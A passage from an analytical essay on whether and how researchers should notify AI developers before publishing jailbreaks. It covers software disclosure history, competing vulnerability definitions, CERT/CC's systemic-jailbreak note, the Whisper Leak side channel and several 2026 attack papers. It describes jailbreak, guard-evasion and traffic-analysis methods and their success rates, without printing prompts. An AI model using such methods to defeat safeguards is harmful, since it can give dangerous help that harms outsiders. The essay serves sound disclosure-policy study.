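# Responsible disclosure when an AI model's weakness is publicly observable behaviour

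## How disclosure works, and why model behaviour is a hard case

Companies that offer large AI models to the public use safeguards to keep the models from giving harmful help. These can include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and replies, and monitoring customers' accounts. Safeguards fail fairly often. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model give help its safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

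Finding one doesn't always take much originality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe research by one of the two that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. (Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.)

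Suppose a researcher with an ordinary paid account tries some techniques she has read about and finds that they still defeat a current model's safeguards. She hasn't broken into any system, and she wants to publish the result. Must she tell the developer first?

Someone with a background in software security will probably say she should tell the developer. The opposite answer is that there is nothing to tell, because the techniques are already published, any customer can watch the model respond to them, and the developer's staff can read the same papers she did.

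People use the word "disclosure" for different acts, which is part of the trouble. Bugcrowd, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other firms, distinguishes a hacker telling the affected company about a flaw from either of them telling the public. With AI models, it helps to separate out an earlier act, observing, which is sending requests to the model and recording its responses. Giving notice is reporting the finding privately to the developer. Publishing is putting it where anyone can read it. The researcher in the example has so far only observed. She could now give notice, publish, or do both. Any customer could have made the same observation, but people disagree about how much that should affect decisions about giving notice and publishing.

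Nobody can really stop her from publishing, either. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reminded federal agencies in its *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* that anyone who knows about a vulnerability can publish it at any time without warning, though doing so could have legal consequences. The "must" in the question therefore refers mostly to a professional norm that comes from software.

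### Coordinated disclosure in software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports between researchers and vendors since 1988. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes a vulnerability broadly, as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Other bodies define the term more narrowly, and the difference matters for models. Coordinated disclosure aims to reduce the advantage that attackers get from a vulnerability while the vendor is still dealing with it.

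Suppose a flaw in a mail server lets a stranger read other people's messages. The finder sends the vendor a report, usually with a proof of concept, which is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. In July 2026 CISA and the US National Security Agency, together with Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, issued guidance for vendors on handling such reports. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends that vendors acknowledge reports within a stated time, such as two or three business days, and receive them through a channel separate from customer support, because support staff may overlook a report or leak it by accident.

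The vendor's staff then triage the report. They check that it is accurate, judge how much harm the flaw could do, and rank it against their other pending work. If the flaw needs a fix, they write a patch or find another control, such as a configuration change. CISA and its partners advise vendors to let the researcher test the fix and to look for other flaws of the same class.

The finder keeps quiet in public during the embargo, the period between notice and publication. Its length may be fixed in advance or negotiable. The embargo ends with an advisory, a public document describing the flaw, its severity and what users should do about it. The advisory normally includes a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. Mail server operators still have to install the patch after that.

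A coordinator such as CERT/CC gets involved when the finder can't reach the vendor, when the two are in dispute, or when the flaw affects many vendors. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC forwards a report to the affected vendors as soon as it practically can and publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. Active exploitation tends to shorten this period, while the need to change a technical standard or the core of an operating system lengthens it. CERT/CC also posts vendors' own statements, including those that dispute its assessment.

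### The quarrel behind the procedure

The security community took a long time to arrive at this, and argued along the way. DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up CERT/CC in November 1988 after the Morris worm spread across the early internet, according to *Communications of the ACM*. The security writer Bruce Schneier describes what followed in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). People reported flaws to CERT/CC, which verified them, alerted the vendors, and published once a fix was available. Since nothing became public without a fix, vendors had no reason to hurry. Some threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

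Full disclosure grew out of frustration with that arrangement. Its supporters published everything about a flaw, often on the mailing list Bugtraq and sometimes with working attack code, to embarrass vendors into fixing it. CERT/CC (2000) announced its 45-day rule on Bugtraq that October. The rule seems like a compromise between the two camps, since it gives vendors time but doesn't let them block publication. According to Government Technology, CERT/CC still would not publish exploits.

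The dispute resumed a year later, when Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, blamed the publication of step-by-step attack instructions for a run of destructive worms. Scott Culp managed Microsoft's security response centre, so he had an interest in the dispute, but his evidence was specific. The worms used the published techniques, in some cases with identical code and even the same file names. He also argued that administrators don't need to know how an attack works to install a patch, and that pressure through publicity had failed to achieve its own aim, because patches had been available for up to a year and few people had applied them.

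(That last point carries over badly to AI models. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it is both the vendor and the one who deploys the fix, and a new filter can protect every customer as soon as the company switches it on. There is no long tail of unpatched machines for an attacker to pick off after the advisory.)

Schneier replied to Culp that the danger from a flaw changes over time. It rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit it, and falls, though never to zero, after a patch. He called the total danger over this period the window of exposure. Advocates of secrecy try to shrink it by limiting how many people know of the flaw, while advocates of full disclosure try to shrink it by getting the flaw patched sooner. Schneier thought the record favoured publication, but he wanted researchers to give the vendor a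 few weeks' notice and then publish on the date they had set. He also opposed handing out easy-to-use attack tools, and thought it wrong to publish hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems if they could do serious harm.

In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) Schneier added what seems to me the most useful observation in the whole dispute

One writer has argued that private notice works only because the vendor expects publication to follow. An insecure product mostly harms its users, he argued, so the vendor treats a flaw as a public-relations problem and acts when it faces publicity. If he is right, a norm of private reporting with no prospect of publication would bring back the situation of the 1990s.

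Microsoft dropped the term "responsible disclosure" in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010). Mike Reavey of Microsoft complained to Computerworld that the term branded anyone who departed from the procedure as irresponsible. The procedure itself stayed much the same. Finders report privately and give vendors a chance to fix the flaw, but if attacks are already under way, finders and vendors may publish early and focus on how customers can protect themselves.

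CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* includes an option between silence and full disclosure. In limited disclosure, the finder tells the public enough to take precautions but withholds the technical details that would help an attacker. For a jailbreak, that might mean publishing how often a model's safeguards failed but not the inputs that made them fail.

### What an ordinary account shows

The researcher in the example works through a public interface, either the chat product or the paid programming interface (API) that any customer can use. She can see what she sends and what comes back, but not the model's internals or most of the systems around it. When she gets a refusal, she usually can't tell whether the model's training or a separate filter produced it. When she gets harmful help, she can't tell whether the monitoring system has flagged her account. She also doesn't know how many other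 customers have done the same thing before her. The developer may have logs that contain all of this information, but people at the company may not know what has been recorded.

She can count how often the safeguards fail. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which a stated judge finds that they failed. Suppose she sends 200 harmful test requests, once each, and the judge (a person, or another model working from written criteria) marks 30 of the replies as real help. The measured rate is 15%, and with a sample of that size the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 20%.

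An attack success rate can be much higher when counted per request instead of per attempt. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can fail once and succeed the next time. If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, and she makes 20 independent attempts at each request, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. She could honestly report 5% or 64% for the same model. The rate also depends on the judge, since a lenient one will count a reply that doesn't refuse but contains nothing anyone could use. An attack success rate is close to meaningless without its denominator, number of attempts and judge.

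### Four assumptions that may not hold

Coordinated disclosure works best when the flaw is secret, it has a specific fix, one vendor is responsible for it, and the demonstration works every time. Software doesn't always meet these conditions, and model behaviour may meet none of them.

An embargo is useful only as long as it keeps attackers from learning what the finder knows. Even for software flaws, CISA and its partners warn that long embargoes don't necessarily reduce risk, because malicious actors may find the same flaw independently. AI tools have made that more likely. In a 2026 thread on the oss-sec mailing list, one participant was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw that turned up in research with a language model, and to stop bothering with embargoes for such flaws. Coopersmith, an engineer on Oracle's Solaris operating system, replied that other maintainers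 receiving similarly large numbers of reports seemed to agree. When a researcher builds a jailbreak from published techniques, part of what an embargo would protect is already public. The researcher may still be able to withhold the fact that these techniques work on this model, and how often. It isn't obvious how much an attacker would gain from learning that, since he could simply try them.

The embargo also assumes that a fix will come and end it. A programmer can correct the faulty line in the mail server, but Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that dealing with a problem in a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. People who work on safeguards disagree about how far this applies to jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google thinks such problems need long-term effort across several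 disciplines. They disagree, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If Google is right, it is unclear what the researcher would be waiting for. But the lack of a fix doesn't necessarily favour publishing either. Schneier, though enthusiastic about disclosure, wanted people to hold back when a flaw could cause serious harm and had no easy fix.

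A researcher must also decide whom to tell. Software has long had flaws that affect many vendors, and CERT/CC exists partly to handle them. With models this may be closer to the normal case, because a technique that works on one company's model often works on another's. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a public note in the same series it uses for software, covers two jailbreaks that affected a number of AI services. A researcher who notifies only the company whose model she tested may leave the others exposed. If she notifies all of them, a leak becomes more likely, because CERT/CC knows well from software that the risk grows with the number of parties who share a secret and the time they have to keep it.

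The last assumption is that the vendor can reproduce the problem by following the report. Cattell and colleagues compare models with a spam filter, which everyone expects to let some messages through. A report that it missed one email is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is valuable. Cases in between require a judgement about frequency, though for a few kinds of output a developer may consider even a single occurrence unacceptable. The researcher also can't stop the model from changing while people check her work. Most consumer models run as closed services, and Cattell and colleagues note that users can't readily see which version they are using and that nobody outside can reproduce a problem once the developer has dealt with it. If her attack success rate drops from 15% to 2% a week after she gives notice, the developer may have acted on her report,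 released an unrelated update, or changed a filter for some other reason, and she couldn't tell which from her user account.

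## When a model's behaviour counts as a vulnerability

People give notice of vulnerabilities, so the researcher needs to know whether the model's harmful replies are evidence of a vulnerability. Organisations that have defined the term disagree. One may treat a finding like the mail server flaw, while another may group it with biased or flattering answers, which a researcher can publish without giving notice.

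### The CVE programme's definition

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, bind the organisations that assign CVE numbers, many of which are vendors. The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also define it as a set of "conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy".

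In the mail server, a stranger who reads your messages harms confidentiality, one who alters them harms integrity, and one who crashes the server harms availability. A jailbreak does not obviously do any of this, because it leaks nobody else's data, changes nothing in storage, and leaves the service running. If integrity were defined broadly enough to be harmed whenever a model does what its developer trained it not to do, it would also cover every wrong answer.

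The second half offers a more promising case for counting jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether it adds to the first half or restates it, and the older CVE wording that Cattell and colleagues quoted in 2024 didn't include it. If it does add something, the case depends on whether a developer's rule against helping with weapons is a security policy. Security policies normally govern who may do what to a system and its data, whereas a refusal rule governs what the system will do for a paying customer. But the rule exists to stop malicious people, and developers enforce it with filters and account monitoring, which closely resemble security measures.

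Under some of the more specific rules, a numbering authority can't base its decision solely on the fact that the product is AI, and it should assign a number whether or not a fix exists. If it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign the number anyway, so that people can at least discuss the problem.

But under one rule, getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique generally isn't a vulnerability. That rule closely fits most safeguards, so it weighs against counting jailbreaks. A filter for harmful requests misses some of them, just as antivirus software misses some viruses. The rule makes exceptions when the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific bug. A universal jailbreak might be evidence that a safeguard is fundamentally ineffective, though a filter that one jailbreak defeats may still stop most people who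 try to get past it.

The programme has been working on guidance for AI. The CVE Board (2025) heard that October that its AI working group had drafted a playbook on when problems in AI products should get numbers, and that most of the problems arise in applications built on models, as opposed to the models themselves. According to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, a security vendor's account and so second-hand, the group's early view was that prompt injections which amount to evading detection generally don't qualify, while those that expose personal data can. (A prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions although it came from someone with no authority to give them.)

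In practice, weaknesses in a model's behaviour sometimes receive CVE numbers and sometimes don't. PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)* describes a way around a chatbot's restrictions that was assigned a number in 2026. Among older cases, Cattell and colleagues report that a weakness in Cylance's malware detector received a vulnerability note from CERT/CC but no CVE number. A weakness that let an attacker build a copycat of a model in Proofpoint's system did get a number, even though exploiting it took a great many examples and their scores. Maugeri's *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025), which analysed AI-related entries from 2021 to 2025, started from the premise that nobody yet knew whether the CVE programme captured such problems adequately.

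The lack of a CVE number is also weak evidence that a problem isn't a vulnerability. Under its *CVE assignment policy*, OpenAI generally assigns numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes and doesn't assign them to problems on its own servers, presumably because customers have nothing to install when OpenAI changes a server. If ChatGPT leaked one customer's conversations to another, that would clearly be a vulnerability, but it might never get a CVE number.

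### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest argument against treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities in models. NVIDIA isn't neutral, since it releases its own models. It would ask two questions about any proposed CVE number for a model. Has the model failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific to this model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it? NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no.

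NVIDIA compares jailbreaking to a kind of SQL injection in which an attacker extracts a database's contents bit by bit through a website that passes on queries without checking them. The database is working as designed, and the fault is in the website. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is likewise applying its parameters as trained, and that the fault is in the application that didn't detect or limit hostile requests. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model in which someone has deliberately planted a hidden behaviour by poisoning the training data.

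This division of labour is useful to someone who downloads a model's weights and builds a product on them, but it helps much less in the researcher's case. She tests a whole service through a public interface, and one company runs the model, the filters and the monitoring. If NVIDIA is right, the fault she found is in the service rather than the weights, but it is still a fault, and she would report it to the same company.

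Whether a problem is particular to one model is a harder question. If a vulnerability number records only that language models can be jailbroken, nobody can act on it. A report that a named version's safeguards failed on 30 of 200 harmful requests is more specific, but the developer could reply that other models would have done about as badly.

### Flaws, relative to what the developer promised

In their Coordinated Flaw Disclosure framework, Cattell and colleagues proposed the term "flaw" instead of broadening the meaning of "vulnerability". A flaw is any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. The intent is the model's stated purpose, including its expected performance. The scope is the range of uses the developer considers valid, together with known limitations. The developer would record both in an extended version of the model card, the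 document that accompanies a model's release.

The same behaviour can be a flaw in one product and not in another, depending on what the company has promised for each. Suppose a company discloses in a language model's card that the model can produce hate speech, but promises in the card for the chat product built on it that a separate detector blocks hate speech. Hate speech from the chat product would then be a flaw in the product, even though the underlying model did nothing its card ruled out. This standard suits research through a public interface, because a researcher can compare what the company promised with the output she got without knowing which component failed.

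Because the developer writes the card, it may be able to narrow what counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues say that the scope section is mainly meant to exclude known issues that the vendor does not intend to fix, or cannot fix, within the next year. One of their sample statements describes a language model with no protections and puts prompt injection out of scope. A developer could presumably declare that known techniques sometimes defeat its safeguards, and a jailbreak using one of them would then not count as a flaw, however dangerous the help it produced. The word "unexpected" could also exclude such jailbreaks, since few people are surprised any more when a model fails against a published technique.

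Cattell and colleagues anticipated some of this, and their proposal wouldn't give the vendor sole authority over what counts. A researcher whose report the vendor rejects could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the vendor's confidential data and advise publication even when an issue fell outside the stated scope. A "common use" clause would cover uses that the developer never intended but that many customers had adopted. The CVE process also has a route for disputes. Vendors usually get the first chance to decide there, but they don't always have the final say. The pilot of Cattell and colleagues' proposal had yet to take place when they described it. Without a working panel, their definition leaves the researcher largely dependent on how much the developer chose to promise.

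The panel would also have to consider statistics. Models have no clean boundary between exploited and not exploited, so the vendor could reject a report whose samples misrepresented the model's usual behaviour. Thirty successes out of 200 requests that the researcher had chosen beforehand would be much harder to dismiss than thirty she had picked out of thousands of attempts, which would be weak evidence of a flaw.

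### Transluce's three conditions

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wrote its own definition of a vulnerability because its staff have to decide whom to tell about each finding. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (version 1.0, 27 August 2026) divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. Transluce generally tells developers about novel security vulnerabilities before it tells the public, and decides case by case how to handle behavioural flaws.

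To be a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and meet three conditions. The first is that it must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help someone make a pathogen, but people disagree about where offensive political speech begins. Agreement matters because it is hard to call a developer late in fixing something that half its customers don't want changed. Still, broad agreement can't be what separates vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws, because Transluce lists the sexual grooming of minors, which almost everyone condemns, among the topics that generally count as behavioural flaws. Clear definition may matter more here, since it is harder to say when a conversation with a teenager becomes grooming than whether a password leaked.

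The next condition explains the grooming example better. Malicious actors must be able to exploit the problem to cause concrete, near-term harm, and it must give them meaningful uplift (ability they wouldn't otherwise have). A chatbot that flatters a user into a bad decision does harm, but no attacker is involved, so keeping quiet about the flaw protects nobody while people go on using the product. For behavioural flaws, Transluce considers, among other factors, whether public knowledge would help consumers choose safer products without giving much help to malicious actors.

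The uplift condition also excludes many jailbreaks. If a user can get a model to give instructions that any search engine returns, the model's safeguards have failed, but the user is hardly better off. This condition is difficult for an outside researcher to judge because an attack success rate doesn't measure uplift. Someone who knows the chemistry or biology would have to assess how much the model helped.

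Finally, a specific technical fix must exist and be feasible. Under the CVE rules, by contrast, a vulnerability should get a number whether or not it has a fix. Both rules make sense for their purposes. People need a common name for a flaw so that they can take precautions, perhaps especially when nobody can repair it. Transluce is deciding whether to wait before publishing, so its third condition is about when notice is useful. If the condition were part of a definition, it would have the odd result that a severe security hole could stop being a vulnerability because it was too hard to fix.

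Most safeguard failures don't meet these conditions, and Transluce classifies them as behavioural flaws, except for what it calls a "small minority" that are severe and widely agreed upon. Some of these qualify because of their subject, such as offensive hacking or biological capabilities, and universal jailbreaks qualify because of their breadth. A universal jailbreak will probably work on some of the most harmful requests, so the researcher doesn't have to show that anyone has used it that way. A jailbreak that only gets a model to write insults would give an attacker very little.

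If Google is right that jailbreaks need long-term work, many universal jailbreaks would fail a literal reading of the third condition, which requires a specific fix. Transluce still includes them. It may have a narrower fix in mind, since a developer can often block the inputs in a report without solving the general problem, but it doesn't explain this in its policy.

### Two jailbreaks and seven vendors

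CERT/CC handled jailbreak reports in 2025. Its note on two of the jailbreaks, VU#667211, lists eight services as affected by the first: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second affected all of these except Meta AI. Each jailbreak worked across the services with almost no change, and CERT/CC took this as a sign of a systemic weakness. It considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many services. The note has no CVE number.

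CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and it published on 25 April. The first five vendors had 50 days' notice, and X had 17. Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is on the list of affected services.

The note includes a reply only from DeepSeek. It lists the status of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and X as unknown and says no statement had been received from them. Elsewhere in the note, CERT/CC writes that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, so some of the six may have replied through another channel. The missing statements don't show whether these companies agree with DeepSeek.

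The report to DeepSeek evidently included what looked like the model's internal parameters and its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. DeepSeek replied on 27 March that the model had hallucinated both, so no information had leaked. It therefore considered the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

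DeepSeek found that nothing confidential had leaked and concluded that this was an ordinary jailbreak, without claiming that its safeguards had held. That argument is reasonable under the first half of the CVE definition. But the note also lists DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "not affected", while the description above it includes DeepSeek among the affected services. Someone who read only the status field would think the jailbreak hadn't worked. CERT/CC still published the note and described the services as vulnerable in the title.

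### Whisper Leak

Around the same time, two Microsoft researchers were preparing to report a weakness much closer to a conventional vulnerability. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone watching a user's encrypted internet traffic can often work out what she is asking a chatbot about. Chat services usually stream a reply in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but an internet provider, a government or a stranger on the same café wifi can still see the size and timing of each piece. An attack that uses such by-products instead of breaking the encryption is called a side-channel attack.

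McDonald and Bar Or sent each of 28 models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each phrasing 100 times. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% only when a classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm. The best classifier scored above 98% on 17 of the 28 models.

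McDonald and Bar Or also projected how the attack would perform on a real network, with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. They estimated that for 17 models, an eavesdropper could pick out 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms. As they say themselves, that estimate needs some caution. Finding no false alarms in at most 11,716 background conversations is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 4,000. At that rate, the eavesdropper would get two or three false alarms for every money-laundering conversation on the network, and would still miss most of the real ones. Even so, the eavesdropper could identify the topic of a private conversation far more often than chance would allow.

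McDonald and Bar Or notified 28 providers in June 2025. That is also the number of models, but their results table shows those models running on eleven companies' services. Microsoft published *Whisper Leak* on 7 November 2025. By then OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had added defences, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, which also reported no sign that anyone had used the attack in the wild.

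None of the defences removed the leak. Padding each piece of the reply with random text lowered the attack's score on one Microsoft-hosted model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending several pieces at once, or mixing in fake ones, had effects of a similar size on another model that was particularly hard to protect. McDonald and Bar Or still thought the padding had probably made the attack impractical for now. They traced the leak to design choices common across the industry rather than a mistake in one company's code.

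Whisper Leak is a security vulnerability under all of these definitions. It harms confidentiality, which is enough for the CVE programme. A company that encrypts its customers' chats implicitly promises that eavesdroppers won't learn what the chats are about, so the leak also goes against the service's intended behaviour. Transluce expects its category to cover traditional threats to confidentiality, although the condition about a specific fix is again only loosely met, because nobody had a complete fix but the providers could still do something useful before publication.

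### Four findings under three definitions

The table applies the definitions to four findings. Transluce classifies sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as a behavioural flaw and universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. The other entries are inferred from the definitions, which mostly do not settle those cases.

| Finding | CVE Program | Flaw, in Cattell and colleagues' sense | Transluce |
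|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | No. There is no security impact. | Yes, if the card promises accurate or candid answers and doesn't list flattery as a known limitation. | Behavioural flaw. |
| Narrow jailbreak | Usually no, as a bypass of imperfect detection, though at least one chatbot bypass has a number. | Yes, if the card promises refusal and doesn't exclude jailbreaks. | Usually a behavioural flaw. A security vulnerability if it concerns something like biological weapons. |
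| Universal jailbreak | Open. It depends on whether a refusal rule is a security policy, and whether the safeguard is fundamentally ineffective. | As for a narrow jailbreak, but harder to reject as an unrepresentative sample. | Security vulnerability. |
| Leak of another user's data | Yes, as a loss of confidentiality, though a server-side leak may never get a number. | Yes, on almost any plausible card. | Security vulnerability. |

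The last row has a precedent. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a CVE entry for GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, where prompt injection could expose the contents of a private issue. A researcher reported it through a bug bounty programme, and later versions of GitLab are not affected. As in a jailbreak, an attacker could use text to manipulate a language model, but this attack could reveal someone else's data.

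A leak of training data is harder to classify. Cattell and colleagues class an attack that got ChatGPT to reproduce its training data as a systematic error. The Google researchers who found it nevertheless told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing, as they would have with a software flaw. NVIDIA would call this kind of memorisation a normal property of models, to be handled in the application. However the leak is classified, it may harm a person whose home address it reveals.

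### What separates behaviour from an exploit

An exploit is what an attacker does to take advantage of a weakness, and behaviour is what an observer sees the system do in response. When a jailbreak works, the input is the exploit, the harmful reply is the behaviour, and the weakness, if there is one, is in the safeguards. A researcher who wants to publish at once might confuse these terms by arguing that a jailbreak is merely behaviour and that a vulnerability needs an exploit. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* takes nearly the opposite view, but also confuses them by treating jailbreaks as the AI equivalent of vulnerability exploitation. A finding can easily involve both an exploit and behaviour, so whether it counts as a vulnerability must depend on something else.

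A failure that an ordinary customer can observe may still be a vulnerability, because this depends on the access an attacker gains, not the access they start with. SQL injection often works through a web form that is open to anyone. Whisper Leak doesn't require a break-in, or even an account with the chat service, since the eavesdropper only watches passing traffic. The access gained can differ between two products with the same weakness. Cattell and colleagues point out that prompt injection may not be a vulnerability in a basic chatbot but may be a serious one in a system that can read a user's email.

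A behaviour doesn't have to be secret to count as a vulnerability. The CVE catalogue lists publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, and a flaw stays in it however widely known it becomes. Whisper Leak built on published attacks that used the sizes of encrypted pieces to reconstruct replies, and Cloudflare had already added random padding in response to one of them. Prior publication doesn't change whether a weakness exists, though it may well affect whether private notice does any good.

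A weakness can appear without anyone changing the product. Under the CVE Program's rules, a numbering authority may treat an old encryption algorithm as a new vulnerability once computers become fast enough to break it. A model's safeguard might similarly become inadequate as more people learn how to get around it.

Only Transluce uses fixability to separate the cases, and mainly to decide whether to delay disclosure. If a behaviour had to be fixable to count as a vulnerability, it would no longer count when the developer's engineers failed to find a fix.

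The amount of harm can't by itself determine whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability. A sycophantic model with hundreds of millions of users might do more damage in total than most software flaws, but that damage doesn't require a hostile person. Whisper Leak requires an eavesdropper, and a harmful jailbreak requires someone who wants the harmful help. Whisper Leak harms the user, whose confidentiality the traditional definition was written to protect. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the victims may be people who have never used the service. Transluce's condition about malicious actors and uplift covers harm to those people, but a definition based only on confidentiality, integrity and availability doesn't, because those are properties of a system.

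Most of the disagreement about jailbreaks seems to be about whether harm to outsiders makes a weakness a security matter. If it doesn't, DeepSeek was right and the researcher has found only bad behaviour. If it does, she can't classify her result from the 15% rate alone. She would have to check what the 30 replies that her judge marked as real help helped with. Thirty rude poems would be a behavioural flaw, but a few replies that gave real help with a pathogen could be a security vulnerability, even at a much lower rate than 15% and even if every technique she used had been public for a year.

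## The argument that published techniques need no notice

A researcher who used published techniques to make a safeguard fail may have nothing useful to tell the developer, even when the failure counts as a vulnerability. Several researchers who published attacks on AI models in 2026 made similar arguments in their ethics statements, and some published without telling any developer first.

### How researchers have put it

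Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, described automated conversations that got past the safeguards of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He published in March without notifying the three companies, "because no novel technical vulnerability was identified". He wrote that the approaches that had worked were widely known and didn't depend on how any one company had built its model. He still left the exact prompts out of the paper because he thought people could misuse them.

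Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *REPRO*. They tested an automated attack on 36 models and published in October. They state that they notified no vendor before submitting the paper, and they give three reasons. All their test requests came from public benchmarks that people continually run on the same vendors' models, so the paper revealed no behaviour the vendors didn't know about. They took their attack strategies from published work, which they cite. And they didn't release the full set of attacks their system discovered.

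Alotaibi and Ahmed offer what they call "responsive disclosure" instead of notice. Any vendor whose model appears in the evaluation can write to the corresponding author, who will send the attacks that worked on that model, the version and date of each test, and the configuration needed to reproduce it. In future work, they intend to notify vendors before submission if their results include "previously unreported attack structures".

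Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, use similar reasoning, but to defend publishing a small model they trained to generate jailbreaks quickly. They argue that they studied a known class of vulnerability and added no "new attack surface". Other researchers had already described the underlying methods and released code for them, so the weakness would exist without *SALSA*. They don't say whether they notified any developer, so they shouldn't be counted among those who decided against it.

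Polyakov and Kuznetsov did notify OpenAI before publishing *Involuntary In-Context Learning* in April 2026, which describes an attack on GPT-5.4. (They work for the security company Adversa AI, not to be confused with the ADVERSA paper.) OpenAI received the full technical details, the results and the prompt templates. Polyakov and Kuznetsov give no date for the report and mention no embargo, so it's unclear how much time OpenAI had. They considered their attack new, so Owiredu-Ashley's reasoning would not have excused them from giving notice. But they argued that hiding the method would do little for security, since anyone with ordinary API access could carry out the attack. They evidently still saw a point in giving notice, because they wanted OpenAI to have a chance to prepare defences before the method became public.

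Kanwat's case (2026), described in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, is closer to the researcher's. Kanwat attacked guards, which are models that check text for policy violations before an application acts on it. For each of five guards, he found a type of attack that made it miss at least 93% of the harmful texts it normally caught. An informal version of the attack had been on his blog since September. In October, before releasing the paper, he reported the attack to the vendors of all five guards, and none had replied when he wrote the paper. He gives the blog post as his reason for not observing an embargo, but he evidently still thought he should notify the vendors.

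These five papers are examples and not a sample, so they can't show how common either practice is.

### The argument in steps

Combined, the reasons make a tidier argument than any of these researchers gives alone:

1. The techniques and the test requests were public before the research began.
2. If they were public, the developer already knows what a report would tell it.
3. Publishing the results without the prompts that worked gives attackers nothing they didn't already have.
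4. A researcher owes the developer notice only if a report would tell it something new, or if publication would give attackers something new.

The argument is valid, so if all four premises are true, she owes no notice. Anyone who thinks she should write to the developer has to say which premise is false.

### Whether everything was already public

This premise is roughly true of Owiredu-Ashley's work. It's less clear for Alotaibi and Ahmed's, because they report that their system often found combinations of strategies that weren't in its starting library. Whether a new combination of old techniques counts as new needs separate treatment, but we can suppose for now that it doesn't.

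What "public" means is still somewhat unclear. Kanwat's attack was public because he had published it himself, about a month before the paper. Nothing suggests he did this to avoid an obligation, and he gave notice anyway. But if prior publication removed the duty to give notice, a researcher could avoid it by first posting a short version on a blog. The premise probably has to be limited to techniques that other people published, or at least to ones public long enough that the developer could reasonably have seen them.

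Publicity also comes in degrees. A paper may describe an idea that takes a skilled person weeks to carry out, and someone may later release a program that does it in minutes. Rajput and Subramanyam's generator is a step of this kind. At an equal number of samples, it succeeded on 45% of test requests against GPT-4o, more than double the rate of the best earlier method they compared. It also produced jailbreak text in 0.04 seconds per prompt, while a comparable earlier generator took 3.46 seconds. The practical gain is smaller, since an attacker still has to send everything to the target model and wait for replies. Fast generation matters because most individual attempts fail. Against an older Llama model, the generator succeeded on 96% of requests with 100 samples for each, but on only 5% with one.

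The class of weakness was old, as they say, but it had become easier to exploit. In Schneier's window of exposure, the danger jumps when an easy-to-use tool appears. The claim that "the techniques were already public" is true of nearly every such tool.

### Whether the developer already knows

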